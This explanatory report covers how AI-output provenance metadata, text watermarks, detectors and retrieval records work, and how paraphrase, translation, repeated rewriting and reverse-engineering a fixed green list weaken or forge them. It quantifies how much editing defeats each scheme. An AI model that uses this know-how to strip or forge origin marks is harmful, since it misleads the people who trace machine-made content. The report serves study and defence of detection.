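# How paraphrase, translation, re-recording and re-performance remove evidence of machine origin

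## What can show that a machine made something?

Text, sound and images from generative AI systems are often hard to tell from human work, so anyone who needs to know where something came from has to rely on technical signals, collectively called origin evidence. Origin evidence is anything from which someone can infer that a machine produced or processed a piece of content. Companies that run AI systems create some of it on purpose, partly because the European Union's AI Act has required them since August 2026 to mark what their systems generate. The rest is a by-product of the way the systems write or of the records their operators keep. All of it can weaken under re-rendering, which means producing the same content again in a new form by rewording, translating, re-recording or re-encoding it, regenerating it with another model, or having a person perform it.

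When a chat model writes a 300-word paragraph on the history of a bridge and exports it as a PDF, up to four things connect the paragraph with the machine. The file may carry provenance metadata, a signed record of the tool that made it. The wording may carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The prose may contain recurring phrasing that detection software can recognize. The company that runs the model may have kept a copy.

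A student now copies the paragraph from the PDF into an email, which leaves the metadata behind. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, lists copy-and-paste among the simple ways such records get lost. The words are the same, so the other three kinds of evidence are intact. Then an editor rewords the text. Each replaced word removes a little of the watermark, and the phrasing gradually changes too. The facts are still the same and in the same order, so the text may still match the company's stored copy.

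Translation into Portuguese replaces every word. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, conclude from earlier research that a text watermark does not survive translation. Any comparison with the stored copy also has to work across languages. If the translator is itself a watermarking model, the Portuguese text can carry a valid watermark that identifies the translator rather than the model that wrote the original. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark because Claude chose every word.

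Finally somebody reads the Portuguese aloud into a phone. The voice is a real human voice, so a test for synthetic speech has nothing to find. What remains is in the words, and a person would have to transcribe them before checking anything. (Had the speaker read out the original English, word for word, an accurate transcript would still contain the original watermark.)

### Four kinds of evidence

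Provenance metadata is a record stored in the file and cryptographically signed by the tool that makes or edits it. The record usually follows the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group. It includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which no longer matches if the content changes. Anyone with a C2PA-aware tool can check the signature. Of the four kinds, this one carries the most detail. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists where the content came from, how it was created or edited, and who signed the information. The metadata works for content of any length because the check does not rely on statistics gathered from the content. However, it is easy to remove because it is separate from the content itself, and Puccetti sees no practical way to attach it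 to short chat messages. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of text detection, points out that a valid signature does not by itself guarantee that the recorded history is true or complete.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. The model's provider adds it during generation or just afterwards, and it remains when the content is copied. Checking for it normally requires the key, the secret value that determines the pattern, so the provider decides who may check. OpenAI has a public tool for images and audio, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their text detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, media, researchers and similar bodies, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations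 case by case. The restriction is a choice, because published research includes designs that let anyone verify a text watermark without being able to forge it.

Post-hoc detectors look for evidence that a text's style contains without anyone having put it there deliberately, and they work without the provider's cooperation. One type is a classifier trained on large collections of human and machine text. The other type uses a language model to measure how predictable each word was, on the reasoning that models tend to pick likelier words than people do. It works best when the measuring model resembles the one that wrote the text, which the person checking usually doesn't know. Anthropic gives simpler examples of stylistic evidence, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". No such detector can be more accurate than the difference between machine and human writing allows. OpenAI withdrew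 its classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy.

A provider's stored records can show that its system generated a text. In a method known as retrieval detection, the provider keeps a copy of everything its system generates and compares a suspect text with that archive. If the closest match in meaning is close enough, the text counts as machine-made. The records are on the provider's server, so rewriting the text cannot remove them, though it can make the match harder to find. Only the provider, or someone it authorizes, can run the search, and one provider's archive cannot help identify another provider's output. Puccetti also sees a conflict between keeping every output and the right to be forgotten in European data protection law.

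### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both reasonable after "The weather today was cold and", but "sugary" is not. Ordinarily, the choice between reasonable candidates depends on a random number. With a watermark, it depends on the key and the few preceding words instead. The reader doesn't notice, since either word would fit. But someone who holds the key can work out which words it would have made more likely at each position and count how often the text matches.

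Puccetti works through an example of the simplest version, in which the key splits the whole vocabulary into new "green" and "red" halves before each word and the model slightly favours green words. The model can still use red words, so it can write "the" when it needs to. In a marked passage of 100 tokens, 72 were green. Chance alone would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the count was 4.4 standard deviations above chance. Unmarked text would score that high roughly five times in a million. An unmarked passage of 91 tokens had 51 green ones, only 1.15 standard deviations above chance. The detector in this example required 4.0 standard deviations to declare a watermark. It needed only the key and the rule for cutting text into tokens, not the model that wrote the text.

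Newer schemes, including the one behind Claude's mark, can leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace only the source of randomness. The detector then averages the scores that the key assigns to the words, instead of counting green words as in the simpler version. Both methods rely on many small agreements that together would rarely occur by chance.

Watermarking depends on the model having a choice of words. Entropy measures how much choice it had at each word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", Anthropic notes, only "Mathematica" will do, so the watermark key cannot affect the choice. A description of a rainy afternoon has high entropy and is easy to watermark. Computer code has low entropy because changing one term often breaks it, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks and AI oversight, expects weaker marks on generated code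 than on generated stories. Proofreading also leaves the model little choice. If it corrects only the commas in a person's essay, only those corrections can carry the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues had two openly available models solve 364 programming problems with and without SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind developed and Anthropic adapted, keeping the random seed fixed. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so those samples contained no watermark to remove.

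### How to read a detection figure

A detector gives each item a score and flags it as machine-made if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of items without the mark, or not machine-made, that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%, so a true-positive rate means very little without the false-positive rate. Most research on text therefore fixes the false-positive rate at 1% and reports the true-positive rate at that point. Puccetti defends this convention, arguing that attributing a person's writing to a machine is the worse mistake.

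Whether a 1% false positive rate is low enough depends on how much human material the detector checks. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 came from a model, with a detector that catches 80% of machine text. It flags 400 essays correctly and 95 wrongly, so about one flag in five is wrong. If only 100 essays came from a model, the correct flags fall to 80 and the wrong ones rise to 99. For providers with heavy traffic, Puccetti mentions a target of one false positive in a million, but a threshold that strict will miss more of the machine text.

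Passage length matters almost as much, because each word adds only a little evidence. All figures below are true-positive rates for unedited watermarked text, at an actual or target false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test | Material | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puccetti, six research schemes on two models | General web text | 83–96% | 96–100% | – |
| OpenAI's own test of its textGrain watermark, from Rijo | Psychology passages | – | about 80% | about 95% |
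| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text on two models | Answers to open-ended questions | – | 39% | 56–59% |

At 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, detection rates run from 39% to 100% with the same false-positive rate. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the schemes. Puccetti's six all shift the model's word probabilities, which produces a strong signal. Nemecek and colleagues tested a gentler setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they used a basic detector although a trained one was available. Subject matter also affects the rates, which OpenAI found were "substantially lower" on mathematics than on psychology. A reader therefore needs at least the false-positive rate and the text length to interpret a detection rate, and needs more than those to compare two products.

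Some studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-made item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item that is not machine-made. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Nemecek and colleagues obtained 0.78 and 0.82 for prose on their two models, but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code. True-positive rates on the same collection of prose were below 60% at 400 tokens. AUROC can look better than these rates because it averages over many thresholds that would lead to too many false accusations to be useful in practice.

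Even a properly stated false-positive rate holds only under certain conditions. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to repeat watermark checks, limits its nominal rate to unwatermarked text selected independently of the key and the detector. A human essay that a model has tidied up is neither marked nor unmarked in the sense the calculation assumes. A lot of ordinary writing is now of this mixed kind, but Nemecek and colleagues describe published error rates for it as sparse.

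### Machine, model or user

A positive result may support the claim that some machine was involved, that a particular model was involved, or that a particular user was responsible. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat a positive result as an answer to "who did this?"

A post-hoc detector gives only weak evidence, mostly for the general claim that some machine made the text. Human prose may happen to resemble model output, as *Who Wrote This?* observes, and a writer may revise heavily AI-assisted prose until it looks ordinary.

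A watermark is more specific, since each provider has its own key. If a text's watermark matches Claude's key, Claude was probably involved, provided that nobody outside Anthropic has learned to imitate the mark. But a woman who writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English also gets a watermarked text, though the ideas are her own, and Anthropic concedes that the mark cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. Puccetti warns that someone could also reverse the meaning of a marked text with changes too small to remove the watermark, so that the provider appears to be the source of something its model never wrote. A missing mark does not show that a human was the author, because the passage may be too short or a different company's model may have written it.

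Standard watermarks can help show that a machine made something, but they do not identify who is responsible for it. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the person, organisation or chat, and OpenAI's text detector does not identify the user either. These are design choices, and *StealthInk* (2025) presents a text watermark that can hold a user ID, a timestamp and a model ID. A provider could get a similar result more simply by giving each customer a separate key and checking which one fits. Nemecek and colleagues stress that no outside test could distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key. Stored records come closest to naming someone, because a provider can log the account and the time with every output. However, the log identifies an account rather than a person, and whoever requested a text may have had no part in publishing it.

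### Ordinary handling and deliberate concealment

Most re-rendering is not meant to hide anything. A website compresses an uploaded photograph, someone takes a screenshot to send to a friend, a newspaper translates a press release, or an editor shortens a draft. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, changing file format, resizing and taking screenshots can strip or break metadata. It added a watermark to its images because a watermark can survive some of these changes. Some people, however, re-render material deliberately to remove evidence of its origin.

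When a screenshot removes an image's credential, no detector can tell from the pixels whether the person meant to remove it. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore draws no conclusion about an image when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

Ordinary handling, such as compression or light editing, damages evidence more or less regardless of what it would show, so tests on a large sample can estimate how much evidence survives normal use. Someone trying to hide machine origin, by contrast, picks the change that does the most damage and may keep making changes. Survival rates from tests of ordinary handling are therefore likely to be too high for the material that investigators most want to trace.

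## Why do rewording and translation weaken a text watermark?

There are usually many good ways to say the same thing, and a text watermark uses a key to steer the model's choice among them. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes nearly every model output as one sample from a vast cloud of possibilities that are about equally good. Anyone who rewords the text picks another possibility without using the key, so the new words match the key only by chance. Because the possibilities are about equally good, the watermark was invisible to begin with, and rewording hardly changes the meaning.

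### Counting green words

The green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the easiest scheme to calculate with. Puccetti's example of 72 green tokens out of 100 uses this type. To choose the green words at each position, the model's software feeds the key and the last few words (strictly, tokens) into a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The green share of the vocabulary, usually written γ, stays the same throughout the text.

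For G green words among T, the detector's score, as Corradetti (2026), in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks*, gives it, is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the excess of green words over chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation.

In an invented passage of 200 words with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give an average of 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the model wrote 100 green words, z is about 8.2, far above the 4.0 that Puccetti's detector required. If an editor then rewrites the passage and only a fifth of the excess over chance survives, the count falls to 60 and z to about 1.6. Roughly one unmarked passage in twenty would score that high by chance. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% needs a z of about 2.3, so it would miss the rewritten text.

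If the passage had been 2,000 words long, the same rewrite would have left 600 green words where chance gives 500. The standard deviation would be 19.4 and z about 5.2, a score that chance would produce in fewer than one in a million passages. The longer text is still detectable, though each part of it was changed just as heavily, because the excess of green words grows in proportion to the number of surviving words, while the noise grows only with the square root of the length.

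The detector therefore needs much more text after heavy rewriting. Halving the excess that survives quadruples the text needed to reach the same z. In the example, a z of 4.0 takes about 48 words of unedited text but 1,200 words of rewritten text. Few emails, exam answers or social media posts are that long, and combining several short texts helps only if they all came from the same model with the same key.

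### Tournaments and entropy budgets

A green-list watermark gives green words a small bonus, which changes the model's probabilities and can make the writing slightly worse. Some newer schemes, including SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain, avoid this.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, which chooses words by tournament. Suppose the model is continuing "The weather today was cold and". The software first samples several candidates, say eight, from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely word can enter more than once, so there may be five copies of "overcast" and three of "grey". The software then uses the key and the preceding words to give every word a separate pseudo-random 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to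 the next round, and the final winner is the word that appears in the text.

The detector recomputes the zeros and ones for the words in the text and averages them. In unmarked text the average is close to one half. When two different words met in a match, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, since a word with a 0 can win only if both words had a 0. When the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the tournament has no effect. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still wins as often as the model's probabilities imply.

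*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes a watermark that uses an entropy budget to limit how much the key influences word choice. Without such a limit, the key can determine every choice, and the model then tends to give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. The software uses the key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random scores, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns. It then calculates new probabilities for each column, which favour the blocks with high scores in that column as far as the budget allows, but which average out across the columns to the model's original probabilities. The key determines which column is used. A fresh random draw, independent of the key, selects a block using that column's probabilities, and then a word within the block. To check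 a text, the detector adds up the scores of each word's block in the right column.

The budget is the share of the model's entropy that the key may remove. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, which gives one bit of entropy, and the key shifts the odds to 80:20 in favour of "grey". About 0.72 bits remain, so the key has removed 28%. In another column the odds are 80:20 in favour of "overcast", and the two words are still equally likely on average. A larger budget makes the watermark stronger but also makes the model's answers more alike.

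### How sparse the surviving watermark can be

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also worked out when edited textGrain text remains detectable. They consider a text of n tokens in which only a share n^−p still carries the watermark. This share shrinks faster with the text's length when p is larger, and stays constant when p = 0. A second number, q, describes how predictable the text is. The model's chance of writing anything other than its most likely word shrinks as n^−q.

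They proved that, with a fixed number of columns and a fixed budget, a long enough text is reliably detectable if p + q is below 1/2, and that no test does better than guessing in the long run if p + q is above 1/2. The square-root rule gives the same boundary. Of n tokens, a share n^−p still carries the watermark, and each of these contributes a signal of about n^−q, so the total signal grows as n^(1−p−q). The noise grows as n^(1/2), so the signal outgrows it only when p + q is less than 1/2.

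Aaronson's older Gumbel-max scheme, in which the key fully determines each word, has a different boundary, 2p + q = 1. The two boundaries are the same when the text is unpredictable (q = 0), but textGrain does worse on predictable text. With 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, for example, the textGrain boundary corresponds to about 630 surviving tokens and the Gumbel-max boundary to about 250. These numbers only illustrate the scaling, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and describes what happens as texts grow without limit.

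The difference comes from rare words. Under Gumbel-max, an unlikely word appears only if its keyed random number is exceptionally high, so a few surviving rare words can be strong evidence. In textGrain, the key can multiply a word's probability by at most the number of columns, so no single word can be such strong evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee therefore attribute the loss to the fixed number of columns. They constructed a small scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and is detectable in a case where textGrain is not. For textGrain as they model it, adding up the scores already reaches the boundary, so a better detector could make fewer mistakes on detectable texts but could not detect the watermark in text beyond it.

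### Why one changed word affects several scores

All the schemes so far compute their random numbers from the preceding words. Suppose the detector uses the last two words and an editor changes "cold" to "chilly" in "The weather today was cold and overcast". Whether "chilly" counts as green is now a matter of chance. The detector also scores "and" using "was chilly", and "overcast" using "chilly and". The model chose both words using random numbers computed from "cold" and its neighbors, so replacing that one word makes three scores random.

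Corradetti turns this into a formula. If each word survives with probability ρ, independently of the others, and the detector uses the h preceding words as context, then the share of the signal that survives is ρ^(h+1). When an editor keeps 80% of the words, 80% of the signal survives with no context, 64% with one word of context and 41% with three. In Corradetti's tests on artificial token sequences with known keys, keeping half of the tokens preserved 49.9%, 24.7%, 12.5% and 6.5% of the signal for contexts of zero, one, two and three tokens, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The result also applies to schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, since it depends only on the use of context.

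Scattered edits also weaken a watermark more than edits grouped together. In the same experiment, with one token of context and half of the tokens replaced, 49% of the signal survived when the replacements formed one continuous block, as when the second half of an article is rewritten, and 25% survived when they were scattered at random. A claim that a watermark survives "25% editing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the edits were distributed.

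In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested their own reimplementation of textGrain, with three tokens of context, on 200-token answers from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 91% of the unedited answers, 63% after replacing 10% of the words at random, and 24% after replacing 20%. Corradetti's formula gives surviving signals of 66% and 41% for those two cases. After a small language model paraphrased the answers, they detected 5%. Paraphrasing also reduced detection of Meta's own watermark from 92% to 6%. OpenAI has not published textGrain's code, so the deployed version may behave somewhat differently.

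### What translation does

Translation is the extreme case. Even a name or number that stays the same gets a random score, because the words before it have changed. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, tested this on 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B. Detection of the green-list watermark fell from 99.9% in English to 2.7% in German and 1.9% in French. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.9% to 2.3% in German and 2.5% in French. These rates are only slightly above the 1% false-positive rate for which the detection threshold was set in English.

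Round-trip translation, into another language and back, restores some of the original words. Studies differ widely on how much of the watermark survives. Corradetti generated 90 passages of 180 tokens with a small language model, using three kinds of watermark, and put each passage through six round trips via German, French or Spanish with conventional machine translation. Of the 540 resulting texts, 464 still had a z above 4. Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025), in *Signature vs. Substance*, found that a round trip through French almost erased the green-list watermark in text from the model OPT-1.3B. The AUROC was 0.95 before editing, 0.80 after a paraphrase and 0.52 after the round trip.

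Much of the disagreement probably comes from how freely each translation system rephrased the text. Corradetti's software translated sentence by sentence, and 59% to 77% of the original tokens came back, depending on the languages. Guo and colleagues used a large language model, which can rephrase more freely. Corradetti's passages also started with a very strong watermark, with a typical z between 9 and 19, so a text could lose half its signal and still pass the threshold. Because round-trip translation can range from light editing to a complete rewrite, a survival rate means little without a measure of how many words came back.

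### Using less context

A watermark that depends less on context should be less fragile. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes the Unigram watermark, which uses no context. It applies one fixed green list to every position in every text, so changing a word affects only that word's score. In Corradetti's round-trip test, 173 of 180 Unigram texts remained detectable, compared with 126 of 180 for a green-list watermark with one token of context.

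Making the same words green everywhere also makes the list harder to keep secret. Anyone who collects enough output can see which words the model overuses and reconstruct the list. That person could then avoid the green words, or use them on purpose to make human writing look like the model's. Schäfer and colleagues cite research that has reverse-engineered Unigram in this way. A longer context hides the pattern better because each list applies in fewer places.

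With a fixed list, the false-positive rate also depends on which list the key produced, because the list affects how many green words unwatermarked text contains by chance. Corradetti measured this effect and found it negligible for a vocabulary as large as a real model's. The main objection to Unigram is therefore that outsiders can easily learn the list, which a provider that sells billions of words of output has to take seriously.

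### Watermarks tied to meaning

Another approach is to base the random numbers on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words. A watermark called SIR does this using embeddings, the long lists of numbers that language models use to represent words and sentences. Text with similar meanings has similar embeddings, so a reworded context gives nearly the same random numbers. But a synonym can still get a completely different score from the word it replaces.

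In 2024 Zhiwei He and colleagues extended SIR to help its watermark survive translation. Their version, X-SIR, groups words with similar meanings and gives every word in a group the same bonus. If a word and its translation are in the same group, the translation can keep some of the signal.

The dual-embedding watermark of Schäfer and colleagues scores tokens by their embeddings instead of sorting them into fixed groups. It computes one embedding for the last three tokens and one for each of the 32 most likely next tokens, then scrambles them all with secret random matrices derived from the key. A candidate gets a larger bonus the more closely its scrambled embedding aligns with that of the context, and a penalty if the two point in opposite directions. "Rain" and "drizzle" have similar embeddings, so they get similar bonuses. The signal therefore fades gradually as the meaning shifts, whereas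 a hash of the exact words changes completely when any word changes.

The table shows detection rates from their test on 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B. A more capable language model did the paraphrasing and translating. The last column measures quality as how often another language model preferred the watermarked text to unmarked text, minus how often it preferred the unmarked text.

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | In German | In French | Net preference |
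|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% | −11 points |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0 |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% | −26 points |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% | −20 points |
| Dual embeddings, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% | −11 points |

Tying the watermark to meaning clearly helps with translation. The dual-embedding scheme still misses about half of the German texts and most of the French ones, but the surface-level schemes miss nearly all of them. The gain over SynthID-Text is smaller for paraphrase, and SynthID-Text is the only scheme in the table with no measurable loss of quality. A weaker setting of the dual-embedding scheme cut the quality loss to 5 points, but detection fell to 35.2% after paraphrase and 43.8% after translation into German.

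Schäfer and colleagues set every threshold to flag 1% of unmarked English text from the same model. They did not measure how much unmarked German or French text the same threshold would flag, and they warn against reading the translated results as detection at a 1% false-positive rate. At a nominal 5% rate, detection rises to 90.4% in German and 75.4% in French, but the same warning applies. A provider would have to calibrate each language separately before accusing anyone, and stricter thresholds might remove part of the advantage.

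These schemes also take more computing time. Generating a text took 4.8 seconds with dual embeddings and 3.8 seconds without a watermark. ATW, the scheme that the researchers found best against paraphrase, took 10.2 seconds to generate a text and another 6 seconds to check it. It detected 64.6% of paraphrased texts but only 1.3% of the German texts. Secrecy is also less certain than for ordinary hashing. The researchers tried one general method of learning the watermark from its outputs, and none designed for their scheme.

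Not all studies agree that meaning-based watermarks resist paraphrase better. Guo and colleagues compared SIR with three other schemes on OPT-1.3B. SIR was the weakest after a paraphrase, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.80 for the green list, and the strongest after a round trip through French, with 0.67. SIR also changed the tone of the writing. A sentiment classifier labelled 68% of the SIR texts negative, compared with 47% of the unmarked ones. The two studies used different models, rewriting methods and measures of success, so neither ranking is safe to apply to a new product. In both studies, however, SIR held up better than the green list in translation.

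### Spreading a coded message

Some watermarks, like StealthInk, also carry a message such as a user ID. A 16-bit message can distinguish 65,536 users. Recovering the message is harder than detecting a watermark, because a single wrong bit points to the wrong user. Only part of the text carries evidence for each bit, so edits also do more harm.

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding redundancy. It first turns the 16 bits into 32 with an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a scratched CD still play. It then adjusts the token probabilities slightly in ten layers, so that each token can carry evidence about up to ten of these bits. The decoder counts this evidence as votes for 0 or 1 on each bit and gives more weight to wider margins, so a vote of 100 to 0 counts heavily and a vote of 100 to 99 hardly counts. It then picks the valid message that best fits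 all the margins, which can correct several wrong bits at once.

WeaveMark recovered the full 16-bit message from 99.0% of unedited 200-token texts written by Mistral-7B. Recovery fell to 81.8% after synonyms replaced 10% of the tokens, and to 36.6% after translation from English to French and back. After the same round trip, none of the five older schemes recovered more than 4.0%, and StealthInk recovered 0.4%. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, recovery after paraphrasing ranged from 49% to 87%, and rewording reduced it more than reordering did. All the texts were known to carry a message, so these percentages are not detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

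In the same paper, Park and colleagues replaced 20% of the tokens in ordinary text and recovered 40.7% of the messages when the watermark used two tokens of context, but only 9.9% when it used four. They recovered 99% from unedited text with either context length. Shorter contexts recur more often, and the scheme leaves repeats unwatermarked to keep the model's probabilities intact, so about 13% of the text carried no watermark with two tokens of context. The texts were long enough that the rest still provided sufficient evidence.

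Carrying a message makes false positives harder to control. A detector that isn't given the message has to find the one that fits best, and unmarked text has many chances to fit one by luck. BiMark, an earlier scheme that works this way, needs a z-score threshold of 4.54 to hold false positives to 1% with 16-bit messages, and 5.55 with 32-bit messages. WeaveMark can set aside two of its ten layers for a plain watermark that carries no message, which lowers the threshold to about 2.3. But those layers no longer help with the message, so recovery of 32-bit messages from unedited 200-token texts falls from 89.8% to 71.2%.

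Longer messages are also more fragile. After 10% of the tokens were replaced, Park and colleagues recovered 86% of 16-bit messages from Llama-3-8B but 32% of 32-bit ones. Quality changed little in their tests, except that a translation score fell from 25.2 to 23.2. A provider that wants to tell more users apart therefore needs a longer message, which is less likely to survive an edit.

### A watermark inside the model

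A watermark added during sampling is lost if someone steals the model and runs it with other software. In *WoE Wrote It?*, Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) instead put the watermark into the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. They train three secretly chosen experts to favour words on a fixed green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through the original model, finds where the secret experts would have been active, and counts the green words that follow.

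A paraphrase damages this watermark by replacing green words and by changing which experts the text activates when the owner replays it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing by another language model reduced detection from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. As a control, which Schäfer and colleagues lacked, the researchers also paraphrased unmarked text. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of it, so the detections that survived paraphrasing are evidence of the watermark.

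Even without rewriting, this method detects only about half of texts as short as 100 tokens. It changed benchmark accuracy by half a percentage point or less for these two models, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by 16.0% and 12.8%. The false-positive rate also depended on how the unmarked text was produced, rising to as much as 5.5% when a model always chose the most likely next word.

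### Rewriting more than once

One paraphrase leaves part of the signal in most of these tests, and another removes part of what is left. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested texts of about 300 tokens from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in words in any order. Corradetti cites its finding that detection fell from 87.9% to 4.86% after five successive rewrites. That was the result in the most damaging condition, and averages after five rewrites were in the low teens.

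The detector used a 5% significance threshold, so it would flag about 5% of unmarked text anyway. A rate of 4.86% means the watermark was, for practical purposes, gone. An average in the low teens means a trace remained across the whole collection, but it was too faint for a detector to tell whether any one of the 300-token texts came from the model.

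## How much editing do deployed text watermarks survive?

Most of the tests so far used small, openly available models. The text watermarks people are likely to encounter are in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, and outsiders know much less about those. OpenAI has published detection rates for edited text. Anthropic describes the limits of its watermark only in words, and outsiders have not had the access needed to measure them.

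### What the companies have deployed

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. OpenAI had also built a text watermark by then but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI worried about how many people a detector would wrongly flag at that scale, and about the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing help. The EU's marking duty took effect in August 2026, and within ten weeks Anthropic and OpenAI both announced text watermarks.

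| Company | Watermark | Text it covers | Who may use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text, since 2024 | Gemini's consumer products | No public tool for Gemini text as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, since August 2026 | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educators, EU civil society groups and some business customers, on application |
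| OpenAI | textGrain, announced on October 5, 2026 | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API text anywhere if the customer turns it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

The companies differ most in where they watermark text. Anthropic does it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region, and users cannot turn it off. OpenAI decided against a global default, so a ChatGPT answer written for someone in Brazil, for example, ordinarily has no watermark. Businesses using OpenAI's API can turn textGrain on for selected models in any country.

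Some text has no reliable watermark even before anyone edits it. Anthropic has been adding the mark to models it launched before August 2026, but on six of them the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the default sampling settings.

In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", but it was still in private preview in early December. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. According to Rijo, OpenAI kept the detector off the public web at launch, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Google has published code for a SynthID-Text detector, which can also return "uncertain", but checking Gemini's text requires Google's key.

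### OpenAI's figures for edited text

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article from the newspaper China Science Daily, describes an editing test on texts of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. The detector found the watermark in 92% of the texts before editing, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and in 17% after synonyms replaced 25%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 80% that OpenAI found for unedited psychology passages, because those passages were only 200 tokens long.

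Editing therefore cut the detection rate from 92% to 17%. OpenAI's target false-positive rate was 1%, so the detector still flagged edited text far more often than it should flag unmarked text. A positive result on an edited passage is still useful evidence, but a negative result provides almost no evidence, because 83% of edited passages and 99% of unmarked ones would test negative. Someone who initially thinks ChatGPT and a person are equally likely to have written a passage should still put the chance of ChatGPT at about 46% after a negative result. If the passage had not been edited, the same result would have lowered that chance to about 7%.

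A rough calculation suggests that about 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit and 37% survived the heavier one. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 2.3 standard deviations above chance. If the scores of watermarked passages vary as much as those of unmarked passages, detection rates of 92%, 66% and 17% correspond to average scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. For the same edits, Corradetti's formula gives 73% and 42% if the detector uses two preceding tokens, and 66% and 32% if it uses three. OpenAI's results are about what one would expect if each changed word also spoils the scores of the next two or three.

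By the same reasoning, a text with a quarter of its words replaced would need about 3,000 tokens, or about 2,200 words, before the detection rate returned to 92%. The real requirement is probably higher. By this calculation, OpenAI's detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens should rise to 98% at 400, but the company measured 95%. Extra length improves detection less in more predictable passages.

A better detector might recover some of the loss. The detector proposed in the technical report on textGrain adds up the scores of all the words. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied how this performs when an editor changes a fixed share of the words. The chance of missing the watermark falls exponentially as the text gets longer, but more slowly with the simple sum than with the best possible test. They propose a replacement that reaches the best rate. Roughly speaking, it counts unusually high scores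 at several cut-offs, and it doesn't require the model's probabilities or the share of the text that has changed. The theorem concerns long texts, so it doesn't establish how far above 17% such a detector would get on 300 words. They also found that a version of textGrain with more columns in its table of random scores could be easier to detect after editing, but only with a detector designed to use the extra columns.

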